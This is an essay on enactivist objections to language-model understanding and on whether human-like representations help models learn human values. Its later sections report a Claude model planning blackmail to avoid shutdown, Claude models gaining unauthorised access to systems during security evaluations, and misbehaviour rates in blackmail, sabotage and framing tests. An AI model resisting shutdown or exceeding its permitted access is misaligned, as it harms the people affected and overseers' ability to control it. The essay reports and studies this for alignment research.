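The enactivist argument starts with biology. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce the parts that produce them. A cell makes its own membrane, for example, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes it. Varela, Evan Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others developed this idea into a theory of mind. The part that bears on language models can be set out in five steps:

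1. A living body is precarious. It has to keep renewing itself, and it dies if it fails.
2. Some things help it to stay alive and others threaten it, so it has something at stake.
3. Because it has something at stake, things matter to it.
4. Things have meaning for a being only if they matter to it.
5. A language model has no precarious body, so nothing has meaning for it.

Varela and Thompson illustrate the argument with bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar is a molecule whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for an organism that needs it. On their view, the bacterium gives sugar this significance through the way it lives, a process enactivists call sense-making.

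Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone isn't enough to get from the first step to the second. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so self-production doesn't allow for things getting gradually better or worse for it. He therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards death and act against it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, but it does nothing when the wax runs low. Adaptivity lets enactivists explain why things matter to a bacterium and not to a flame.

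The step from survival to human meaning is harder to defend, since people care about chess, justice and roses, and some die for a cause. In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher extend the argument to habits and ways of speaking, which also last only as long as people keep them up. Someone can therefore have a friendship or a reputation at stake as well as a life. This fits people better, but it leaves open why a pattern in software couldn't also be precarious in the relevant way. An enactivist can reply that human habits belong to an organism that can die, but would then have to explain why biological death is so special.

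*LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (Chemero, 2023) argues that a science of cognition has to study people as embodied, social animals in their material and cultural surroundings. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero says that things matter to us because "we are committed to our survival", while language models "don't give a damn". Chemero accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense, but denies that it is intelligent in the way people are.

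Chemero also says that language models make things up and neither know nor care whether what they say is true. Knowing and caring need separate evidence. The study of Gemma's true-or-false answers found internal features that distinguished true statements from false ones and affected the model's answers, but a system could use such information without caring about the truth. Making things up is poor evidence that a system lacks a body, since people do it too and developers can make models more accurate without giving them bodies.

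In *Intertwined Creatures*, Chemero (2026) argues that the mind depends as much on the people someone interacts with as on their body and environment. On this view, a robot with a precarious body but no social life would still lack part of what makes a human mind.

### Algospeak and the stakes of language

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply enactivism to language in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argue that strong claims about language models rest on the false assumptions that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. In their view, language is something people do together, and it requires a body, participation with others and precariousness. They say language models have none of these.

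Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak, the coded language that people use online to get past automatic moderation. People write "unalive" instead of "kill", for example, so that a platform won't hide a post about suicide. A user who gets this wrong may lose an audience, an income or contact with people who could help. When moderators learn the code words, users have to find new ones. Birhane and McGann use the example to show people creating language because they have something at stake.

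A model may not know a new code word that was absent from its training data, but it can now search the web, and it can often work out the meaning from context, as people do. The delay in learning new code words is therefore weak evidence that models can't understand such language. The difference in stakes is harder to dismiss, because a chatbot loses nothing if a platform removes a post that the chatbot helped to write, while the user loses the audience.

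Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replies that nobody claims models contain a complete language or complete data. That may answer the charge about hidden assumptions, since an incomplete model might still understand a great deal. But it doesn't address the argument about stakes, because even a complete model might have nothing to lose.

### Goals without survival

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that survival is one difficult goal among many. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting events, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say an agent on the internet could meet all four conditions if it received consistent feedback about the things its symbols referred to. They accept that prediction alone doesn't require such grounding, since language models predict text very well.

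Their example is a software agent that has to earn a certain amount of money. It could sell code, build small programs, see which work paid best and do more of it. A person would set the goal, transfer the money and get past checks designed to block bots.

This challenges the enactivist's second step, because an agent could have something to gain or lose without having to stay alive. But Ma and Narayanan assume in a footnote that computing power and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs almost nothing. This removes the need to obtain the energy that keeps it going, which enactivists consider essential to a living thing. If the agent failed to earn the money, only the person who wanted it would be worse off.

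Ma and Narayanan also treat feelings, consciousness and the ability to choose new goals as human qualities that intelligence doesn't require. They write that an "uncaring" program could still be intelligent, and Chemero could agree. They explain how a system might solve hard problems without a living body, but don't settle whether anything would matter to it.

### Meaning borrowed from human lives

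Another reply is that meaning comes from living beings, but a system does not have to be alive to use it. A model could learn from people's writing what matters to them, and why, even if nothing matters to the model itself.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes the surrounding text, or "co-text", from the wider context of people's lives. A message such as "The roses arrived" might accept an apology, confirm a delivery or be a joke. The people involved know which because of what has happened between them. A model has only the co-text, but Durt argues that co-text can make up for the missing context "remarkably well" because people's lives have shaped its patterns.

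Cuffari and colleagues partly agree. They call language models "phantoms of our own languaging" and say that purposes structure the models' output because people's purposes shaped the training text. But they deny that the models have purposes of their own. In their example, a friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, start to worry or disagree with how the speaker sees things, while a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely.

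Developers could train a chatbot to object to the eleventh complaint, but the enactivist would say that it still wasn't tired or worried. The steering experiments on Claude's emotion concepts wouldn't refute that, since they tested how the concepts affect behaviour. So human text can explain how a model without a body talks sensibly about bodily life. Whether the model means anything by what it writes depends on the fourth step of the argument, that meaning requires things to matter to whoever uses the words.

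This step has the least support. People can understand facts that make no difference to them, such as the number of moons around a distant planet. An enactivist can reply that we understand such facts only because we learned to think and speak through things that did matter to us. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that every system has to learn this way.

### Tools, robots and simulated deaths

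Whether software agents and robots count as embodied depends on the definition. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as a presence in physical space, which includes robots but excludes programs that work online. The Donders Institute, in *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?*, suggests that chatbots "act through" the bodies of users who read their answers and act on them, so a chatbot may share in a user's body even though it has none of its own.

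In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turn Birhane and McGann's conditions into criteria for judging artificial systems. By their criteria, a body doesn't have to be physical, but it must have a continuing state that limits the system's actions and changes as a result of them. The table shows some of their judgements. "No" includes systems that only partly meet a condition.

| System | Body | Participation in language | Precariousness |
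|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | No | No | No |
| Personal software agent with memory | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that carries out tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Conversational agent with a body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agents in DECIDE-SIM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their example of a task robot is SayCan, which uses a language model to choose actions that fit a person's instructions. It has a body, but its conversation with the person doesn't continue in a way that changes them both. In DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents operate in a simulated world, lose power each turn and shut down permanently if they run out. They can negotiate for more power or threaten one another.

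A coding agent is a borderline case. If it deletes a tool or fills its disk, it changes what it can do next, much as an injury limits an animal. But Chen and Chen say that an agent needs more than stored notes to have a body.

They also built a simple agent whose health starts at 350 and can only fall. In each encounter, a partner asks it a question. The agent can answer or refuse, and can ask the partner for protection. At full health, before random variation, the choices cost roughly this much:

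| Action | Health lost with protection | Health lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | Not possible | 4 |
| Refuse and ask for protection | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Answer and ask for protection | 1.75 | 5.75 |

If *p* is the chance of protection after answering, an agent that answers loses an expected 1.75 + 4(1 − *p*) points. An agent that stays silent loses 4 points, so answering is better when *p* is above about 0.44. Damage roughly doubles as health approaches zero, so an agent that never speaks lasts about 60 encounters.

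The agent learns from experience how likely each partner is to respond to different kinds of request, then favours actions that should prolong its life. Chen and Chen report that its choices depended on its health and its history with particular partners. When they reset its body, its words still influenced partners but no longer affected how long it survived. That last result follows almost directly from the reset, so the experiment is more useful for showing that researchers can vary what a system has at stake while keeping other things the same.

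Chen and Chen's agent has something like a life to protect but very little language. It chooses among four actions, and another part of the program turns the choice into fixed text. The agents in DECIDE-SIM have a language model's full abilities, but the model itself survives when one of its characters runs out of power. Chen and Chen can also save their agent and run several futures from the same point, which nobody can do with an animal.

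Strict enactivists are therefore unlikely to accept either as alive. Cuffari and colleagues cite three conditions for being an agent: a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, regulate its interactions with them and do so according to its own norms. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applied these conditions to language models, and Cuffari and colleagues report that the models failed because people maintain them and their training goals come from outside. A health score that is fatal only because programmers decided so has the same problem. A machine that had to find energy, repair itself and build its own parts would challenge the argument much more strongly, because an enactivist who rejected it would have to explain why those activities make a bacterium's life matter to the bacterium but don't make the machine's matter to the machine.

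### Why similarity scores don't persuade enactivists

Representational similarity analysis compares internal states, but many enactivists deny that thinking consists of such states. Evan Thompson describes a view he shared with Varela, that the mind "is not located in the head" but belongs to a whole organism in its environment. On this view, cognition depends on processes that connect brain, body and surroundings, and in social animals also on interaction with others. Two systems could have identical tables of distances between their internal states for concepts such as roses and hammers, even if only one took part in these processes.

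The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further, arguing that basic minds can be directed at things without representing them, according to a review of their book *Evolving Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A frog's internal states can vary with the presence of flies and have the biological function of helping it catch them. Hutto and Myin say that this is enough to explain the frog's behaviour, without supposing that any of these states means "there is a fly". They reserve such content, which can be true or false, for more complex minds.

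Hutto and Myin accept that brain states vary with things in the world, so using a probe or encoding model to find similar relationships in a language model doesn't count against their view. Steering experiments are more relevant because they show what the model's states do. But a strict enactivist can still say that the activity those states influence isn't the activity of a living being.

The scores do matter for the weaker claims. If text-only models came to represent touch and movement just as people do, the prediction that they need sensorimotor systems would be wrong. The same result would not weaken the argument about life, because under that argument a model could copy the structure of human thought without thinking.

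### Whether evidence could count against the view

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents language models as a dilemma for enactivists, who had long held that the kind of linguistic competence these models show requires sense-making. Either the models are sense-makers without biological bodies, or the competence doesn't require sense-making. The paper recommends the first option and describes the models as a new kind of sense-maker with a technological form of embodiment. Enactivists would then have to work out which parts of their theory apply to every mind and which apply only to living ones.

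Chemero is closer to the second option, as are Cuffari and colleagues. They accept that models use language fluently but deny that anything matters to the models. They can still hold that a mind requires life, but they give up a testable prediction. The paper argues that this also weakens the enactivist account of people, because if a system can talk about the world so well without sense-making, it is less clear what sense-making contributes when people talk about it.

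An enactivist can answer that the theory should be tested on interactions, where its predictions differ from those of theories of internal representation. Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart ran an influential experiment of this kind in 2009. Pairs of blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a line and felt a buzz when it met the other person's cursor, a fixed object or a decoy that copied the other person's movements at a distance. They tried to click only when they had found the other person, and about two-thirds of their clicks were correct.

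But after feeling a buzz, people were about as likely to click for the decoy as for the real cursor. They succeeded because they met each other more often than they met the decoys. When two people touched, both felt it and turned back, but when someone touched a decoy, its owner felt nothing and moved on. Their success therefore depended on how they interacted, which would be hard to discover by studying either person alone. The experiment supports explanations based on interaction, but it doesn't show that the participants have to be alive, because simple programs can also produce these repeated encounters.

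Shaun Gallagher has suggested treating enactivism as a philosophy of nature, a general picture of how mind and life fit together. No single experiment could refute such a picture, though scientists could still find it more or less useful. This is a reasonable defence of enactivism as a guide to research, but it means the theory gives weaker support to a confident claim that models understand nothing.

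Researchers can test the narrower claim that having something at stake changes how a system learns language. They could put two groups of otherwise identical agents on a moderated network where they had to invent code words to communicate. In one group, mistakes would permanently reduce an agent's ability to act. The other group would receive the same information about its mistakes but suffer no lasting loss. If the agents with something to lose consistently developed more flexible language, that would support the enactivist account of what stakes contribute. If both groups did equally well, enactivists could still say that neither group meant anything by its words, but they would have to give up the claim that precariousness explains how people adapt language as they do in algospeak.

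## Whether human-like representations help a model learn human values

Developers want language models to act on what matters to people. Value learning is the process of acquiring human values from examples, feedback or text. Nobody can give a system feedback on every situation it will face, so it has to extend a limited number of human judgements to new cases. Similarly, a parent who scolds a child for stealing sweets expects the child to leave the neighbour's bicycle alone too. A system that groups actions as people do should be better at extending judgements in this way.

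### An experiment with 50 actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and buying a nice cup of coffee. They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality or for one of nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and compassion.

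The researchers then built a similarity table from each of 20 language models. For 16 of them, they measured distances between the models' activations for the descriptions. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate how related the actions were. The models' tables had correlations with people's table ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. GPT-4's table had the highest correlation, but even it wasn't very close to people's.

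A simple program, not the language models, did the learning. It started with only one model's table as information about the actions. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's average human rating. It learned from 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The program uses similarity to extend feedback. In a simplified case from the paper, it has feedback on two actions and must judge a third that is equally similar to both:

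predicted score = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *s*)

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known scores relative to neutral, *s* is the similarity of the two known actions, and *c* is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Suppose people rate stealing a quarter and collecting illegal items from the post office at 30 points below neutral each, and *s* is 0.5. If refusing to pay a taxi driver has a similarity of 0.6 to both in the table, the program predicts 0.6 × (−60) / 1.5, or 24 points below neutral. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts only 4 points below neutral and might try not paying.

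The results fitted this account. For morality, when the program's table was more human-like, it tended to earn a higher average reward on new actions (a correlation of 0.63) and choose fewer immoral ones (−0.69). Judging by the formula, the similarities between old and new actions should matter most. When the researchers measured how human-like the table was on those pairs alone, the correlation with reward rose to 0.77. More human-like tables also went with higher rewards on new actions for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

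The benefit was smaller while the programs were still learning. Those with more human-like tables earned more reward for morality, but they also chose slightly more actions that people had rated below 50. According to Wynn and colleagues, these were mostly rated just below 50, and severely immoral choices became rarer.

Two further tests make it more likely that the tables caused the difference. Gradually moving each model's table towards the human table improved its results. In a control experiment with a table based only on the number of characters in each description, the program chose immoral actions on 438 of 1,000 turns in the final phase, compared with 18 when it used the human table.

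However, there were only 20 models, several of them closely related, so the correlations are less certain than they appear from the very small reported p-values. People may also have considered morality when judging similarity, for example by rating two thefts as alike partly because both are wrong. If so, a human-like table already contains some of the moral judgements the program is supposed to learn, and the result is weaker evidence about representations in general.

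### From the experiment to current systems

Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play the game themselves, with earlier actions and rewards listed in the prompt. The correlation between human-like similarity judgements and reward fell to 0.1. Developers had already trained these models on human preferences, and most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice during the whole game, so there was little room for better representations to help.

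No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and harder choices. Today's chatbots don't need a thousand rounds of feedback to learn that people disapprove of theft, so a more useful experiment would test how they apply what they know when the right action is less obvious or conflicts with another goal.

In the closest recent parallel to Wynn and colleagues' experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the documents a model was trained on instead of its similarity table. The documents discussed a specification of how the model should behave, and the model was trained on them before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. In both experiments, the same feedback generalised differently because the learners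 started with different understandings of it.

### Finding "harm" in a model's own terms

Suppose developers want to train a system to do no harm. They can label some plans as harmful, but the training has to connect those labels to something the system represents. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which of a system's own representations correspond to the things people care about. (An ontology here is the set of categories a system uses to describe the world.)

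Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, illustrated the problem by imagining a machine that has to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. If the machine later finds a better theory of matter that doesn't use atoms as basic units, the definition may no longer match anything in its model of the world. "Harm" is much harder to define than "diamond", so developers have even more reason to want a system that already has the concept.

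Human values would be easier for a model to learn if it represented the world as people do. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and most learners find roughly the concepts people use, a capable model will already have something close to the human concept of harm. Researchers could then need only a modest number of plans labelled as harmful or harmless to locate that concept, and they could check it by steering. If the model instead uses unfamiliar concepts, "harm" might correspond to a complicated combination of many features, and a probe could fit the labelled plans but misclassify new ones.

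But a model that understands people well will have other concepts that fit the same labels. One is "what a reviewer would call harmful", which matches actual harm whenever reviewers understand a plan, as they probably do for most plans they label. The two concepts differ when the harm is hard to see, as with a food additive that damages people's kidneys after ten years. Convergence with human representations would give the model both concepts, but it wouldn't determine which one the model learns to apply in training. Developers could make actual harm the better fit by including cases where reviewers first approved a plan and later discovered the damage.

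### When 99% agreement is not enough

Even if a model learns the right concept, its version may not match people's exactly. For example, a model might consider 10,000 plans for running a delivery company, 2,000 of which people would call harmful. It might agree with people on 9,900 plans, or 99%, but reject 50 harmless plans and accept 50 harmful ones. It would then accept 8,000 plans in total, and a plan picked at random from these would have only about a 0.6% chance of being harmful.

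Now suppose the model looks for the plan with the most punctual deliveries. Skipping drivers' rest breaks saves time, so if the model doesn't count exhaustion as harm, the plans it wrongly accepts will tend to score well. Suppose one in five of these plans has excellent punctuality, compared with one in a thousand of the harmless plans.

| | Accepted by the model | Excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless plans | 7,950 | about 8 |
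| Harmful plans | 50 | 10 |

If the model chooses from the plans it rates excellent, the chance of a harmful one is now 10 in 18, or 56%. If the plans it rates highest are all mismatches, a thorough search will always pick a harmful one. The average rate of agreement doesn't show this because it counts every plan equally, while the search selects only from the highest-rated plans.

One reply is that current training doesn't search this hard. A language model usually writes one or a few plans, roughly as its training text and feedback suggest. If it drew ten accepted plans at random and took the best, the chance of a harmful one would be under 2%, assuming that plans outside the excellent group all score alike. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even AIs with alien motivations can follow instructions safely in the situations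 where a failure would be serious, and that developers therefore don't need a perfect copy of human values. The essay criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

This is a good reply to the claim that any mismatch leads to disaster, but whether it holds depends on how developers use the system. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring attempts, is itself a kind of search, and it can find ways to score well that nobody intended. Developers can also have a model write thousands of plans and keep the best. An easy precaution in the example would be to have people check the top 18 plans instead of a random sample, though this works only if they can recognise the harm when they read the plan.

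The type of plan a model misjudges matters more than how many it misjudges. People disagree about harm too, and if two thoughtful people would differ on 300 of the 10,000 plans, a model that differs from one of them on 100 may not seem unusual. But disagreements between people are often about borderline cases, and those affected can object. A model's mistake is more dangerous if it lets through a plan that nearly everyone would condemn.

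### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model can represent harm accurately without being motivated to avoid it, just as a con artist can understand what hurts people and still hurt them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Claude model that planned to use an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The model wrote that this "could be considered blackmail" but gave priority to its assigned goal.

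Something similar may have happened outside fictional tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning suggests that the models had some idea of what they shouldn't do and found reasons to do it anyway.

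Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, proposes an explanation for how someone can know about something without caring about it. He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns a model of the world almost from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved circuits that make some situations feel good and others bad. These innate drives include pain and hunger, and Byrnes thinks they also include the roots of compassion and the desire for approval.

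On this account, people develop values as they connect what they learn to these drives. A child learns to recognise that his sister is crying, but an innate reaction makes her distress unpleasant to him. Without that reaction, he would know she was crying but wouldn't mind. Two systems could then have the same representational geometry but pursue opposite goals, because the distances between representations don't show which states a system seeks or avoids. Byrnes expects that an AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning, with nothing like our social drives, would be ruthless however well it understood people.

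The opposing view is that a language model can pick up human motives, or something that works like them, from text. It learns to predict what people write, and developers use its predictions as its own words. A model that has learned how a kind person answers a grieving friend will tend to answer that way. Byrnes accepts that this turns predictions into behaviour, but points out that people don't work this way. Someone can predict that an angry colleague is about to swear without feeling an urge to swear. People imitate others largely because their drives make them want to.

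Some evidence suggests that models learn whole characters from text. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI. Evans's leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes which character the model plays. In human writing, a person who is dishonest in one situation is often dishonest in others, so a model trained on it may learn to link these behaviours.

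The same tendency can spread good behaviour, but the character need not be a person. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned to expect from AIs in science fiction. In another test scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Its better values seemed to depend partly on the Claude character, which would be strange for a person's values.

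Later training could also weaken the resemblance to people. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* considers models given huge amounts of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It argues that we shouldn't expect such a model's persona to resemble a person with the same traits, because the model and the person learned so differently. If so, Byrnes's worry becomes more relevant as developers rely less on human text and more on reward.

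Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, explains the gap in terms of character instead of drives. Steering experiments show that emotion concepts influence what Claude does, but Zare distinguishes this influence from a stable disposition, such as the courage or honesty that Aristotle thought people acquire through habit. Zare argues that a system needs a body to regulate in order to have a character, so that good and bad states matter to it. It also needs continuity over time and a model of itself that ties its history to lasting values.

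Zare's requirement for a body is close to the enactivist view that things matter only to living beings, and it faces the same objection that a system might behave reliably well for some other reason. Zare does not claim to have ruled out every alternative design. Zare's practical point, that answers evaluators approve of are weak evidence of good values, doesn't depend on the body requirement. Researchers should therefore check whether a system's values remain stable when the situation or the incentives change.

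### Whether trained values carry over

Kutasov and colleagues ran this kind of check on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They compared the effects of different training data. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
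|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI explained its reasons worked much better. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The effect of this data depended heavily on the quality of the answers. For the final version, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

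The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on scenarios like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike those it had trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on scenarios like the test.

In a related experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some stories described a character's inner life, such as how it handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Kutasov and colleagues hoped these stories would lead a model that had learned about people to generalise as a psychologically healthy person might. They don't know whether this is why the stories worked, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked equally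 well.

These results fit the idea that a model can use a human-like understanding of reasons to extend its values, but they don't establish it, because the researchers did not measure how human-like the models' representations were. The experiments also used older models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarising experience rather than reporting a single experiment, but the summary covers newer models and more kinds of training. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that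 the most obvious training generalised poorly, and their successes came from careful training on one family of problems.

Lindsey adds that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The blackmailing model's motives were visible in what it wrote, but a later model's might not be. Researchers would then have to look for concepts such as harm and deception in that model's activations, which is easier if those concepts resemble human ones.

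In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would. But Hubinger is still very worried about future models, so even a favourable view of current models' values doesn't imply that the same methods will keep working.

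### Pain and fatigue

Many judgements of harm depend on what bodies can bear. If models represent bodily states less well than other things, their mistakes about harm will be systematic. They will tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, such as the exhaustion a delivery plan causes its drivers. A search for plans can exploit these mistakes, because ignoring people's pain or need for rest often makes a plan cheaper or faster.

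The evidence for such a weakness is mixed. Recent models rate how strongly words relate to the senses much as people do, but models seldom mention inner states unprompted. A model might therefore describe a 14-hour shift as exhausting when asked about it, but leave this out when someone asks only for the fastest schedule. Developers could reduce that risk by having the model list the physical effects on everyone involved before it recommends a plan.

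Wynn and colleagues' experiment can't show how serious the problem is, because its 50 actions came from a collection about justice and none involves physically injuring anyone. Most concern fairness, such as demanding an A for handing in one paper. A better test would use pairs of plans that people consider equally harmful, where one plan costs those affected money and the other causes them pain or fatigue. If a model objected to the first kind more often, that would be evidence that it gives too little weight to harms felt in the body.

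People who can't feel pain are a useful comparison for models without bodies, much as blind people are for colour. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people born unable to feel pain. The participants rated the pain of situations described in words about as other people did, and they recognised pain in faces. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, their ratings were lower and more variable. What they had learned from others seems to have been enough for familiar descriptions, and an expression of pain could make up for their lack of experience.

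A model trained on human text may understand pain less well when those who feel it don't describe it. Babies, animals and people with severe dementia don't write about what hurts them, so the model has to rely on what other people notice and write down.
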